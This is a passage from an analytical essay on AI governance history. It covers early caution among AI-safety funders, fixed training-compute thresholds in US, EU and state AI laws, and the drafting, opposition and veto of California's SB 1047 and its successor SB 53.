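His advice was also close to Flynn's. He suggested that people build credibility over years of service and prepare for an "AI crunch time", when governments and companies would make the most important decisions. He guessed that, if it came this century, it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060. Open Philanthropy did support research and advocacy for the few goals it considered clearly worthwhile, such as certain technical safety research and wider awareness of how hard it is to be sure that an AI system is safe.

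A commenter doubted that anyone had seriously tried to find good goals. The commenter had recently asked several research groups about gaps in their work, and they had repeatedly said that nobody was doing this kind of policy research. The commenter had found it fairly easy to identify useful goals, such as equipping the people who will have to make decisions about AI to make them well. Muehlhauser replied that a fair amount of such work existed but was not public, and that it had usually failed to convince anyone who didn't already agree with its conclusions. Even the goal of making governments better informed about AI lacked consensus, though some objectors thought it unimportant rather than harmful.

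He revised his position in April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. Muehlhauser (2023), in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, quoted his earlier statement and wrote that "much has changed since then". He now favoured twelve measures, including:

- a licence requirement for developing the most capable models and for assembling large clusters of advanced chips
- safety tests, some of them by an independent auditor
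- reports to a regulator about AI incidents
- clearer liability for developers whose systems cause harm
- a way to shut down large computing clusters quickly in an emergency

Muehlhauser sat on the board of Anthropic, which would have to follow some of these rules, though he was unpaid and held no shares.

The revision was more modest than it looks from the list. He warned that none of the twelve ideas had received enough scrutiny, that any could do more harm than good, and that many experts opposed each one. He published them because many people had been asking him for ideas after recent advances in AI. Within the previous year, he had also gone from weakly favouring government funding for AI research to thinking it probably harmful, because it might bring advanced AI sooner.

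Two of the questions that Flynn left open in 2017, on liability and on research funding, had thus received tentative answers, but experts still disagreed. This supports Klevanoff's view. The most visible change between 2021 and 2023 was that people outside the field started asking questions, and even uncertain answers then seemed worth giving.

### Funders and contact with policymakers

General advice against advocacy matters less if advocates can get funding anyway. In August 2022 weeatquince (2022), a forum user with experience of policy work, complained in *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund* that almost nobody would fund them. The Long Term Future Fund makes grants to individuals and small groups for work on risks to humanity's future. Its published reports listed one grant for influencing policy, which went to weeatquince in 2019, and staff mentioned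 at least one more. weeatquince knew of five other applicants who had all looked competent, including three groups that wanted to start think tanks, and the fund had rejected all five.

This account relies on weeatquince's recollection and what others had told them, and weeatquince had a stake in the matter as an applicant. Some applicants reportedly heard that their projects carried serious risks that the fund could not specify. Others learned that an anonymous person had vetoed a grant, and that the fund could not say who or why. Another reported concern was that a project might succeed and then be hard to shut down if the fund came to dislike it.

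Applicants cannot fix a problem if nobody will tell them what it is. As weeatquince pointed out, vetoes also add up, which is the spoiler case in practice. Funders and policy workers also seemed to disagree about what made a project safe. Funders wanted to back very senior people they already knew well, while policy workers thought it mattered more to choose the right kind of project and plan for its risks. Policy workers also noted that senior people often bring political baggage.

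Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, objected that the post caricatured his questions to weeatquince. He said he was probably the most sceptical of the managers about policy work. He had seen attempts to put sympathetic people into government fail many times, and people in policy had told him it was hard to think clearly once inside. He also considered such efforts somewhat uncooperative towards everyone else. He was sceptical of technical safety research too, but thought a bad research project would do less damage than bad advocacy.

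The fund's head, Asya Bergal, distinguished research about policy from contact with policymakers. The fund regularly paid for policy research, including the work of the Centre for the Governance of AI. It set a much higher bar for projects involving contact with policymakers, a choice she defended. She could think of three grants for such projects in the previous year, two of them for new projects.

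Habryka said that nearly all policy applicants asked the fund not to write about them, and that it often referred the good ones to private donors. The published record therefore made funders look more reluctant than they were. He added that CSET had received Open Philanthropy's largest grant to date, and that he knew of at least another $20 million for policy projects. Those sums show that funders did not reject policy work as such, but they don't fully address the complaint, which was about new projects by less established people. weeatquince had already named CSET as an example of the exception funders made for very senior people they trusted.

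### A norm or a shortage of people

It is still disputed whether a norm of caution kept people out of the field or the field only looked cautious because it had too few people. In the 2022 discussion, Muehlhauser said he broadly disagreed with weeatquince and agreed with Bergal. His own explanation the year before had put the shortage of suitable people first. He estimated that there were a few thousand committed longtermists, few of whom had the skills for AI governance, and said that Open Philanthropy had struggled to find enough good projects to fund. Flynn had also described the field as short of managers and administrators. In a later discussion of why the field had produced so few concrete proposals, one participant said that many people had been working on policy detail or calling for it, but that their work hadn't received enough attention.

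Others remember something closer to a norm against policy advocacy. One commenter, who had once recruited for AI safety research, recalled being pessimistic about policy from about 2018 to 2021, mainly because no known policy seemed likely to help. They also described young people who decided what was worth doing by following whoever had the most status, and admitted recruiting for a secret research programme without knowing enough to judge it. Another commenter blamed funders for about 90% of the lack of concrete proposals. These are personal recollections, written after ChatGPT had made caution look worse, and hindsight may have made them more clear-cut.

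The two explanations are hard to separate because each reinforces the other. If funders set a high bar, fewer people train for policy work or apply for money, and the field then looks short of talent. weeatquince had the impression that capable people were not starting projects because they believed there was no money, whether or not that was true. A fund manager who doubts that there are enough good candidates, in turn, has a reason to set the bar high. The best evidence for a norm is what the cautious people themselves wrote. Flynn described a "wide consensus" in 2017, and Bergal described a higher bar in 2022. The norm discouraged concrete proposals and contact with policymakers by untested people, but it did not discourage studying policy or taking a job in government. Without it, the amount of advocacy would have depended on how many able people were willing to do it, and nobody seems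 to have counted them.

Parts of the disagreement persist now that AI policy is no longer neglected. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* (2026) reports that Anton Leicht accused some advocates of recklessly trying to make AI a bigger political issue, with effects they could no longer control. Alexander McCoy replied that the real problem was an "anti-politics" that still had a lot of influence in AI safety.

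## Fixed compute thresholds in early AI laws

Flynn worried in 2017 that people would turn AI policy into law before they understood the problem. The compute threshold, a legal trigger set at a fixed amount of computation used to train a model, is the obvious candidate for such a mistake. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps on decimal numbers. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and three American states have since passed laws with the same number.

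### Why lawmakers chose training compute

A law on the most capable models has to pick out those models somehow, preferably before they do any harm. Nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists, and experts disagree about which tests to use. A developer can work out training compute in advance. For a standard language model, a good approximation is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

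where parameters are the model's weights and tokens are fragments of words. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which makes roughly 3 × 10^23 operations. A model that used a trillion parameters on every token would cross 10^26 after about 17 trillion tokens.

Outsiders can roughly estimate the compute used in a training run from the number of chips and how long they ran. Biden's order also set a threshold for computing clusters, at a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at this maximum would perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days, though real training runs reach only a fraction of that speed.

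The EU's AI Act relies on this predictability. According to its preamble, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, training involves "the upfront allocation of compute resources", so companies should know beforehand that they will cross the threshold. They have two weeks to notify the EU's AI Office.

Compute thresholds are also attractive because more compute has tended to produce more capable models. In 2020, OpenAI researchers showed that language models get steadily better at predicting text as compute grows. The relationship between text prediction and dangerous abilities is much less regular, and most of the dispute over thresholds is about that relationship.

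People close to AI safety proposed this measure early. In July 2023, Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI and many co-authors published a plan for regulating frontier models that gave 10^26 as an example of a possible threshold. The order followed three months later. This makes the threshold a reasonable test of whether early entrants lock in bad choices, though it doesn't show that officials took the number from the paper.

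### The thresholds in six legal texts

The figures below come from the legal texts: the order as printed in the Federal Register (2023), the European Commission's *Article 51*, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), and two bills, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) and *California SB 53* (2025). The copies of the last two are from AGORA, an archive of AI laws.

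| Instrument | Compute trigger | Cost or revenue test | Who may change the compute figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Over 10^26 operations, or over 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Secretary of Commerce |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Over 10^25 FLOP | None | European Commission |
| California SB 1047 (2024, never law) | Over 10^26, or at least 3 × 10^25 spent on fine-tuning a covered model | Compute worth over $100 million, or over $10 million for fine-tuning | A state agency, from 2027 |
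| California SB 53 (2025) | Over 10^26, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yearly revenue over $500 million for the heavier duties | The Legislature |
| New York RAISE Act (as amended in 2026) | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | The Legislature |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | The General Assembly |

The three state laws enacted so far require even developers with less than $500 million in revenue to publish a short report on each new frontier model and to report serious incidents. Larger developers must also write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's regulator has a general power to make rules under the act, but the clause granting that power doesn't mention the definitions, so the regulator probably can't change the threshold.

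### How a fixed number ages

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and that the compute behind the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year. If C is the compute of the largest model today, T is the threshold and g is the yearly growth factor, the largest model reaches the threshold after

years = log(T / C) / log(g)

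With these figures, T / C and g are both 5, so training compute would take one year to reach the order's threshold. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so on this trend a model would have crossed the threshold in spring 2024, about five months after Biden signed the order.

Epoch AI estimates that the first publicly known models trained with more than 10^26 operations were probably xAI's Grok 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, both released in February 2025. A month earlier, President Trump had revoked the executive order that set this threshold.

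The EU's threshold was lower, at 10^25 FLOP, or about half of GPT-4's training compute. In December 2023 the Commission expected it to cover GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. By June 2025 Epoch had identified more than 30 models above it. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26.

Developers also learn to do more with the same compute. Epoch's researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. The table combines this with fivefold growth and starts from a legal threshold equal to the compute of the largest model at the time.

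| Years after the law | Compute of the largest model | Compute needed to match the largest model of year 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^26 |
| 1 | 5 × 10^26 | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10^28 | 4.4 × 10^24 |

After three years, the threshold is more than a hundred times too low to single out frontier models and more than twenty times too high to catch every model with the abilities that worried its drafters. Changing it in either direction makes one of these problems worse, so anyone who wants to update it has to decide which of the two purposes it should serve.

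California's legislators did not fully decide whether the compute threshold in SB 53 should rise with the frontier. SB 53 directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend definitions that keep the law aimed at models "at the frontier", which implies raising the threshold over time. But the legislators also acknowledged in the law's opening findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that this may require further legislation.

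### Hooker's objections and Heim and Koessler's defence

In May 2024 Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, both then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued that training compute was the best available measure for deciding which models need closer scrutiny. It correlates with capability, and regulators can measure it early and verify it from outside. They accepted that compute was an imperfect proxy for risk, and thought regulators should use other evidence, such as tests of the model, to decide what a developer must do.

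Sara Hooker, who ran the research lab of the AI company Cohere, criticized this general approach that July in "On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy". She called the existing thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small models were outperforming much larger ones from a year or so earlier. She also pointed out that no model then in public use had exceeded the order's threshold, so the threshold rested on a prediction that new dangers would appear at a scale nobody had observed.

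The two papers agree more than they seem to. Hooker wanted thresholds that change over time and are combined with other measures of risk, and Heim and Koessler also wanted regulators to update the threshold and add other measures. The remaining dispute is whether a crude measure is good enough to start with. Later developments have mostly supported Hooker's view of how well compute tracks capability.

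In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, so that the small model acquires many of the same abilities with a fraction of the compute. The drafters of the EU's AI Act and New York's legislators both anticipated this. The EU act's preamble counts compute used to generate synthetic training data toward the act's compute threshold. New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute. The amended RAISE Act has no such clause because its definition of a frontier model now follows California's, which counts compute for the original training run and any later changes to the same model but doesn't mention compute used for a separate "teacher" model.

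Efficient training can keep a capable model below a threshold even without distillation. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model in 2024 with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about a third of the EU's threshold and about a thirtieth of the American one, yet V3 was competitive with leading American models.

Reinforcement learning also complicates the count. After a model has learned from text, its developer sets it problems and adjusts it towards whatever worked. This used a tiny share of training compute in 2023 but has grown quickly since. In September 2025 Epoch concluded that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, though it was newer and generally more capable. OpenAI seems to have started from a smaller model and used more compute on reinforcement learning, which at the time gave larger gains for the same compute. Epoch expected this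 to be temporary, since reinforcement learning would soon need very large amounts of compute too.

SB 53 counts compute used for reinforcement learning, which addresses part of this objection. But suppose a developer's old model used 1.5 × 10^26 operations and its better successor used 7 × 10^25. Under the state laws, the developer must publish a safety report for the old model but has no obligations for the new one.

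The laws don't count inference, the compute used to run a finished model. Many recent models give better answers if they run longer on each question. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, argued in 2025 that the effect on regulation depends on how this compute is used. If customers pay for it with each question, the strongest abilities will be expensive, at least at first. If a developer uses it internally to produce training data for the next model, a threshold may miss much of what made that model capable.

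Some critics would regulate companies instead of models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in 2025 that laws should apply to companies that meet a test such as yearly spending on AI research. That would solve the GPT-5 problem, because OpenAI remains a large developer whichever model it releases. But it would not cover a small company that distils another company's model.

### Copying, inertia or deliberate choice

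State legislators took the number from Biden's order, as the wording shows. The order referred to 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", and SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act all use the same phrase. SB 1047 also copied the order's definition of a computing cluster almost word for word, including the network speed of 100 gigabits per second. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, noted at the time that the bill's threshold mirrored the order's. Federal officials reused the number in a January 2025 rule on exporting model weights, which the Trump administration dropped that May.

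Lawmakers copied the figure, but that isn't lock-in if they had good reasons to. The other changes the drafters made may help show whether they had such reasons.

The thresholds changed quite a lot as states wrote their own laws. None of the states adopted the 2023 executive order's lower threshold for biological models. New York's bill originally combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a $100 million cost test, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), but the final version matched California's coverage. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that a revenue test identical to California's replaced the old definition of a large developer. Illinois then modelled its act on the California and New York laws, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

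Illinois legislators were willing to depart from California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists their additions, which include yearly independent audits that neither other state requires. But the legislators kept the same definition of a frontier model, most likely because companies would rather check once than three times whether they are covered. In Arthur's terms, each state that adopted the 10^26 threshold made it more valuable to the next state. This is path dependence, but a common threshold has a real benefit, and states might reasonably accept a mediocre number to get it.

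The revenue test was also changed deliberately. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, records that the bill's authors raised the threshold from $100 million to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns. The test protects small companies as 10^26 operations become affordable, but this solves only half of the ageing problem, because the test can't bring in a capable model that falls under the compute threshold. It also leaves a laboratory with billions from investors and nothing yet on sale with only the lighter duties.

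SB 1047's $100 million cost threshold, rather than its compute threshold, would eventually have determined which models the law covered, because $100 million buys more operations as chips improve. The state agency could have changed the compute threshold but not the dollar amount, which would only have risen with inflation.

The best evidence about inertia comes from California's proposals to let officials update the rules. Under SB 1047, an agency would have set the compute figure by regulation from 2027, and the summary in the California Legislature's *SB 1047* describes yearly updates. An earlier version of SB 53 gave the state's attorney general a similar power to adjust which developers the law covered. The committee analysis lists the replacement of that power with a yearly report of recommendations to the Legislature as one of the changes made to answer opposition.

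The first frontier AI bill had a flexible compute threshold, which was replaced by a rigid one a year later in bargaining with the bill's critics. Their position was understandable, since an official who can redefine a law's scope can extend it to new companies without a vote. But it isn't fair to blame the rigidity on early advocates for failing to foresee that the number would become outdated.

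The federal government later took a different approach. In 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which uses a classified benchmarking process to determine whether a system's cyber capabilities make it a "covered frontier model," according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order, as published in the Federal Register, leaves the decision to the director of the National Security Agency and sets up a voluntary framework for developers. The government's earlier use of a 10^26 threshold evidently did not prevent this change. But an executive order is much easier to replace than a statute, and a secret test is easier to accept in a voluntary scheme than in a law with fines.

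Lawmakers copied the compute threshold and have kept it mainly by choice. The expert group whose report SB 53 was meant to implement considered the alternatives in 2025 and found training compute the most attractive measure of its kind, though best combined with others. Inertia may become a reason later, but nobody seems yet to have tried and failed to change a state's threshold, which would be a sign of lock-in.

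### The first-filter reply, and the power to update

Supporters of compute thresholds reply that a threshold only determines which models get closer scrutiny. How far this is true depends on the law. In the EU, a model that crosses the 10^25 threshold is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and so to pose systemic risk, the category with the heaviest duties. Companies can contest this with evidence about what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its number of users or access to tools. It could have designated DeepSeek's V3 this way.

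The state laws have neither route. They classify a model as a frontier model if it exceeds 10^26, regardless of how harmless or dangerous it is. Each large developer must also define its own capability thresholds and explain what it will do when a model reaches them, which adds a kind of second stage. Compute determines which companies must look for dangerous abilities, and the companies' own tests determine what happens next, which is close to what Heim and Koessler recommended. A threshold that is too low does little damage, since including a harmless model only creates some paperwork for its developer, but one that is too high matters more because it leaves the public with no report at all.

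The other reply is that lawmakers can correct the number. All six texts anticipated this in some way:

| Instrument | Provision for updating | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Commerce to define the criteria, then update them regularly | Commerce proposed a rule in September 2024 that kept 10^26. The order ended before the rule was final |
| EU AI Act | Commission to amend the threshold when necessary | The figure is still 10^25 |
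| SB 1047 | Yearly regulations from 2027 | Never in force |
| SB 53 | Yearly recommendations, the first due by 1 January 2027 | No amendment yet |
| RAISE Act | Yearly report from 2028 with any recommended changes | Not yet due |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly report from 2029 with any recommended changes | Not yet due |

None of these measures appears to contain a sunset clause, which would make the threshold lapse on a set date unless legislators renewed it. Biden's order came closest, since its threshold of 10^26 operations applied only until the Commerce Department produced its own definition. But the order gave Commerce no deadline, so the threshold could have stayed in place indefinitely. SB 1047 set its agency a deadline, but if the agency missed it, the original threshold would still have applied until the agency acted.

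The default matters because officials often leave it in place. The European Commission can change the threshold through delegated acts, which take effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. This is far easier than passing a law. Yet the number of models above 10^25 grew from about two to more than thirty while the threshold stayed the same. The Commission may think the threshold is still right. Algorithmic improvements, which the act names as a reason to amend it, would justify a lower threshold, just as larger training runs would justify a higher one.

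Commerce's proposed rule is a clearer case of officials reviewing the compute threshold and keeping it. The department raised the network speed in the definition of a cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, so it was evidently willing to change other figures in the order.

The state reports will arrive late. If training compute grew fivefold a year from early 2025, when the first models crossed 10^26 operations, the largest models would use about 20 times the threshold when California's first report is due, about 100 times when New York's is due, and about 500 times when Illinois' is due. Growth may well be slower, as GPT-5 suggests, but the reports are only advisory, and legislators would still have to pass an amendment to change the threshold.

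California's review may also favour changing the compute threshold over replacing it with a different kind of test. SB 53 asks the Department of Technology to prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify, which were the original arguments for using compute. Kumar and Manning suggest a moving threshold that would cover every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run so far. They expect it to cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year through 2028. But developers would have to know the size of their rivals' largest runs, which companies rarely publish, and a model with dangerous abilities would no longer be covered once a competitor had trained one with more than ten times the compute.

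## California's SB 1047 and the reaction to it

SB 1047 was the first frontier AI bill to reach an American governor, and it is the example most often cited by people who argue that early AI safety advocates overreached. A small safety group helped write it, and much of the AI industry united against it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same state senator. Comparing the two bills shows which parts of the first attempt survived.

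### Who wrote the bill

Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The fullest account from supporters is on Astral Codex Ten, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who shared their aims and relied mostly on anonymous sources who had worked for the bill. By his account, the bill began partly when someone asked a woman he knew to explain AI risk to a state senator. She worked out her pitch in the car on the way, and a few months later she heard that the senator had taken it to heart and wanted to help. Wiener had also been going to "AI salons" in San Francisco, where researchers, activists and amateur philosophers discussed the technology's future.

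Californians call an outside group that promotes a bill, and often helps to draft it, a sponsor. SB 1047 had three:

- The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was the lobbying arm of the group behind the 2023 statement on extinction. Alexander assumes that it supplied much of the technical expertise.
- Encode Justice was a youth organisation that teenagers had founded to campaign on AI.
- Economic Security California Action, a progressive nonprofit, wanted the benefits of AI to spread widely. It contributed the idea of CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics and others who could not afford their own.

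California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in its April version, also lists Senators Roth and Stern as coauthors.

### What it required, and how it changed

The final bill covered only models that exceeded the compute threshold and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol. The developer also had to follow the protocol and publish a redacted copy. Before releasing the model, the developer had to test whether it could cause a "critical harm", and could not release it if the risk was unreasonable. Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes a model committed with little human oversight.

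The bill also required developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours, and let employees report dangers without retaliation. It required cloud companies to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, and up to 30% for later violations. The attorney general could also seek damages or a court order forcing a developer to comply.

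Legislators amended the bill ten times, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, a record of its progress. The version of March 2024 was harsher. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for senators, describes these features, all of which had gone by August:

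- A developer had to decide before training whether it could "reasonably exclude" that the model would have a hazardous capability, and certify the answer under penalty of perjury. A developer that could not do so had to meet further safety duties.
- A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would review these certificates and issue standards.
- A court could order a developer to delete a model.
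- The bill also covered models that performed about as well as those above the compute threshold, whatever they cost.

The final version replaced the certificate with a duty to take reasonable care, a familiar standard in American law, and replaced the Frontier Model Division with a nine-member board that would approve regulations. The amendments also added a burden by requiring audits every year instead of only "as appropriate," as in the March version.

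### The votes and the veto

Opposition to the bill grew as it advanced, even though the final version was less strict than the one the Senate passed in May. The Senate vote on 21 May was 32 to 1. No committee member voted against the bill until July, when the Assembly's judiciary committee approved it by 9 to 1. The appropriations committee approved it by 11 to 3 in August. The Assembly passed it by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the amended version by 30 to 9 the next day.

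In the roll call recorded in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024), seven Democrats voted no, two Republicans voted yes, and 15 members did not vote. The 48 votes in favour came from 60% of the 80-seat chamber. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly, and California's legislators have not overridden a governor since about 1980.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) gave two main reasons for vetoing the bill. It covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. It also applied strict standards to large models even for basic tasks, without considering whether a model handled sensitive data or was involved in critical decisions. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing.

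Newsom vetoed the bill but agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. He wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and rejected the argument that California had no role in regulating national security risks. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that he recruited experts the same day to help the state with AI.

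Newsom's objection to the bill's focus on model size is hard to take at face value. The March version's performance test would have covered some cheaper models, but legislators had removed it. Most critics wanted the bill to cover fewer companies. SB 53, which Newsom later signed, also covers only models above the compute threshold, regardless of how people use them. A more charitable reading is that he wanted independent experts to endorse the approach first, which they did in 2025.

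### Supporters and opponents

In April 2024, the visible opposition to SB 1047 was a coalition of trade associations, including the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group. The best-known companies and politicians to oppose the bill did so later.

OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill. OpenAI argued in August that it would slow innovation and drive talent out of California, and that the federal government should handle national security. Meta, which let anyone download its Llama models, objected to being held responsible for what others did with them. Andreessen Horowitz, a large venture capital firm, ran the loudest public campaign. Other investors who opposed the bill included Reid Hoffman, Garry Tan of the startup incubator Y Combinator, and Ron Conway, a prominent donor to Newsom.

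Anthropic changed its position. In July it asked for amendments, including dropping the new state office and limiting the penalties that could be imposed before any harm occurred. After legislators made many of these changes in August, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Astral Codex Ten counts this as support, which slightly overstates his position. Elon Musk, who owned the rival developer xAI, posted in August that California should probably pass the bill.

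Among prominent AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supported SB 1047, while Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Andrew Ng opposed it. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom asking him to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, publicly opposed it. Both the letter and Pelosi cited Li without mentioning that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her company.

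Opponents also criticized Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety, for holding a stake in Gray Swan, an AI safety company. They argued that he stood to gain from the rules he was promoting. He gave up the stake. Early critics used one entrant's financial interests to discredit a proposal, though it is hard to find a legislator who changed sides because of it.

Unions helped the bill more than they influenced its contents. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, endorsed it largely because its members feared that AI would copy their voices and take their jobs. Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed the bill, noted that some of the actors who backed it dismissed catastrophic risk.

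A poll that opponents commissioned described SB 1047 in very unfavourable terms. Supporters and critics then agreed on neutral wording for another poll, in which Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25%.

### Three claims checked against the text

Some opponents claimed that developers could go to prison, which had some basis in the March version's perjury clause. Perjury means knowingly swearing to something false, so an honest mistake would not have been a crime. The March version also excused good-faith errors if the developer reported them promptly and stopped using the model. Still, developers had reason to dislike swearing that they could rule out a dangerous ability in a model they hadn't trained yet. The claim was wrong from late August, because the final text has no perjury clause and provides only for civil lawsuits.

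The effect on open models is harder to judge. Li argued in *Fortune* that the shutdown requirement, or "kill switch", would devastate open-source AI because developers can't switch off copies that others have downloaded. The final text defines a full shutdown as covering only models and derivatives "controlled by a developer", which excludes those copies.

But the release rules could still have affected open models. The developer had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives would cause a critical harm, and derivatives included other people's copies with modest fine-tuning. Anyone who has a model's weights can train its safeguards away. A developer whose model could give serious help with a biological weapon might therefore have been unable to publish the weights lawfully, while a competitor that kept its model on its own servers could have relied on safeguards. Supporters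 would reply, reasonably, that such a model shouldn't be open, but Meta was right that this is a restriction on open models. The bill would have changed nothing for most open models, because they cost far less than $100 million to train. It also excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

The broadest claim was that the bill would cripple California's AI industry. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, welcomed the veto, saying the bill would have "stifled AI innovation". Small startups would have had no duties as developers, because their models would have fallen below the bill's cost thresholds. Alexander also argues that, because prediction markets had given the bill a 33% chance of becoming law, the veto should have raised share prices by about a third of the damage that investors expected from it. Shares in Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft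 rose about 0.5% on average, the same as the market.

This shows that investors did not expect the bill to be disastrous for these companies, but they could still have expected smaller losses. If they had thought it would cut the companies' value by 3%, the veto would have raised share prices by 1%, which an ordinary day's trading can hide. Startups and their investors complained the most, but they have no public share prices to check.

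### The case that it backfired

Before 2024, the largest AI companies had mostly said they welcomed regulation. They made voluntary safety commitments at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in May 2024. Wiener presented SB 1047 as a "commonsense measure" that turned those commitments into law, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. Companies could ignore their voluntary commitments, but the bill would have let the attorney general sue them for damages and a tenth of their training costs.

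According to the backlash interpretation, a small group that few legislators had heard of pushed for SB 1047 before it had enough allies to win. The original bill included penalties for perjury, a new regulator and new legal terms. These provisions united companies that normally compete with one another, and let their investors warn that engineers could go to jail. By the time the sponsors had fixed the worst provisions, their opponents had built contacts in Sacramento, recruited members of Congress and learned that a well-funded campaign could beat a popular bill. Andreessen Horowitz later helped to fund Leading the Future, the super PAC network. Every frontier AI bill since has faced opponents who were already organised, and SB 53 passed only after dropping most of what had made SB 1047 strong.

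Some observers who wanted AI regulation support part of this. In *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Kohler and Klaus (2024) wrote that the bill became "a lightning rod" partly because its first version contained arguably needless provisions, such as perjury penalties, and unfamiliar language that might have affected open models. The number of no votes also grew even though each round of amendments was meant to make the bill easier to accept, which is consistent with this account.

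### The case that it worked

The bill's sponsors described the same events as progress. *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), by Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, claimed that the bill had brought AI safety to the forefront of a national movement. The sponsors had a strong incentive to say this on the day they lost, and one of them was much gloomier in its own statement. In Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), its director wrote that the veto forfeited the country's most promising opportunity for guardrails.

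Alexander gave more specific reasons for optimism. Safety advocates had shown that they would oppose large technology companies, and left-wing writers who had suspected them of being industry stooges began to see them as possible allies. Most legislators and voters turned out to be on the advocates' side. He expected a policy victory the next year or the year after.

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced an expert working group led by Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment. Alexander expected nothing from it because Li had opposed the bill. But its final report, in June 2025, took catastrophic risks seriously and recommended transparency rules, whistleblower protections, incident reporting and outside evaluation of models. Wiener had introduced SB 53 early that year with only whistleblower protections and CalCompute,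 and he added transparency duties after the report. Anthropic endorsed the bill, the Legislature passed it in September, and it took effect in January 2026.

The link from SB 1047 to the working group is unusually direct, because Newsom created the group as his alternative to signing the bill. He had also publicly committed to some kind of safety rules in his veto message, so it would have been awkward for him to reject a second bill that followed his own experts' advice.

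### What SB 53 kept

| Provision | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
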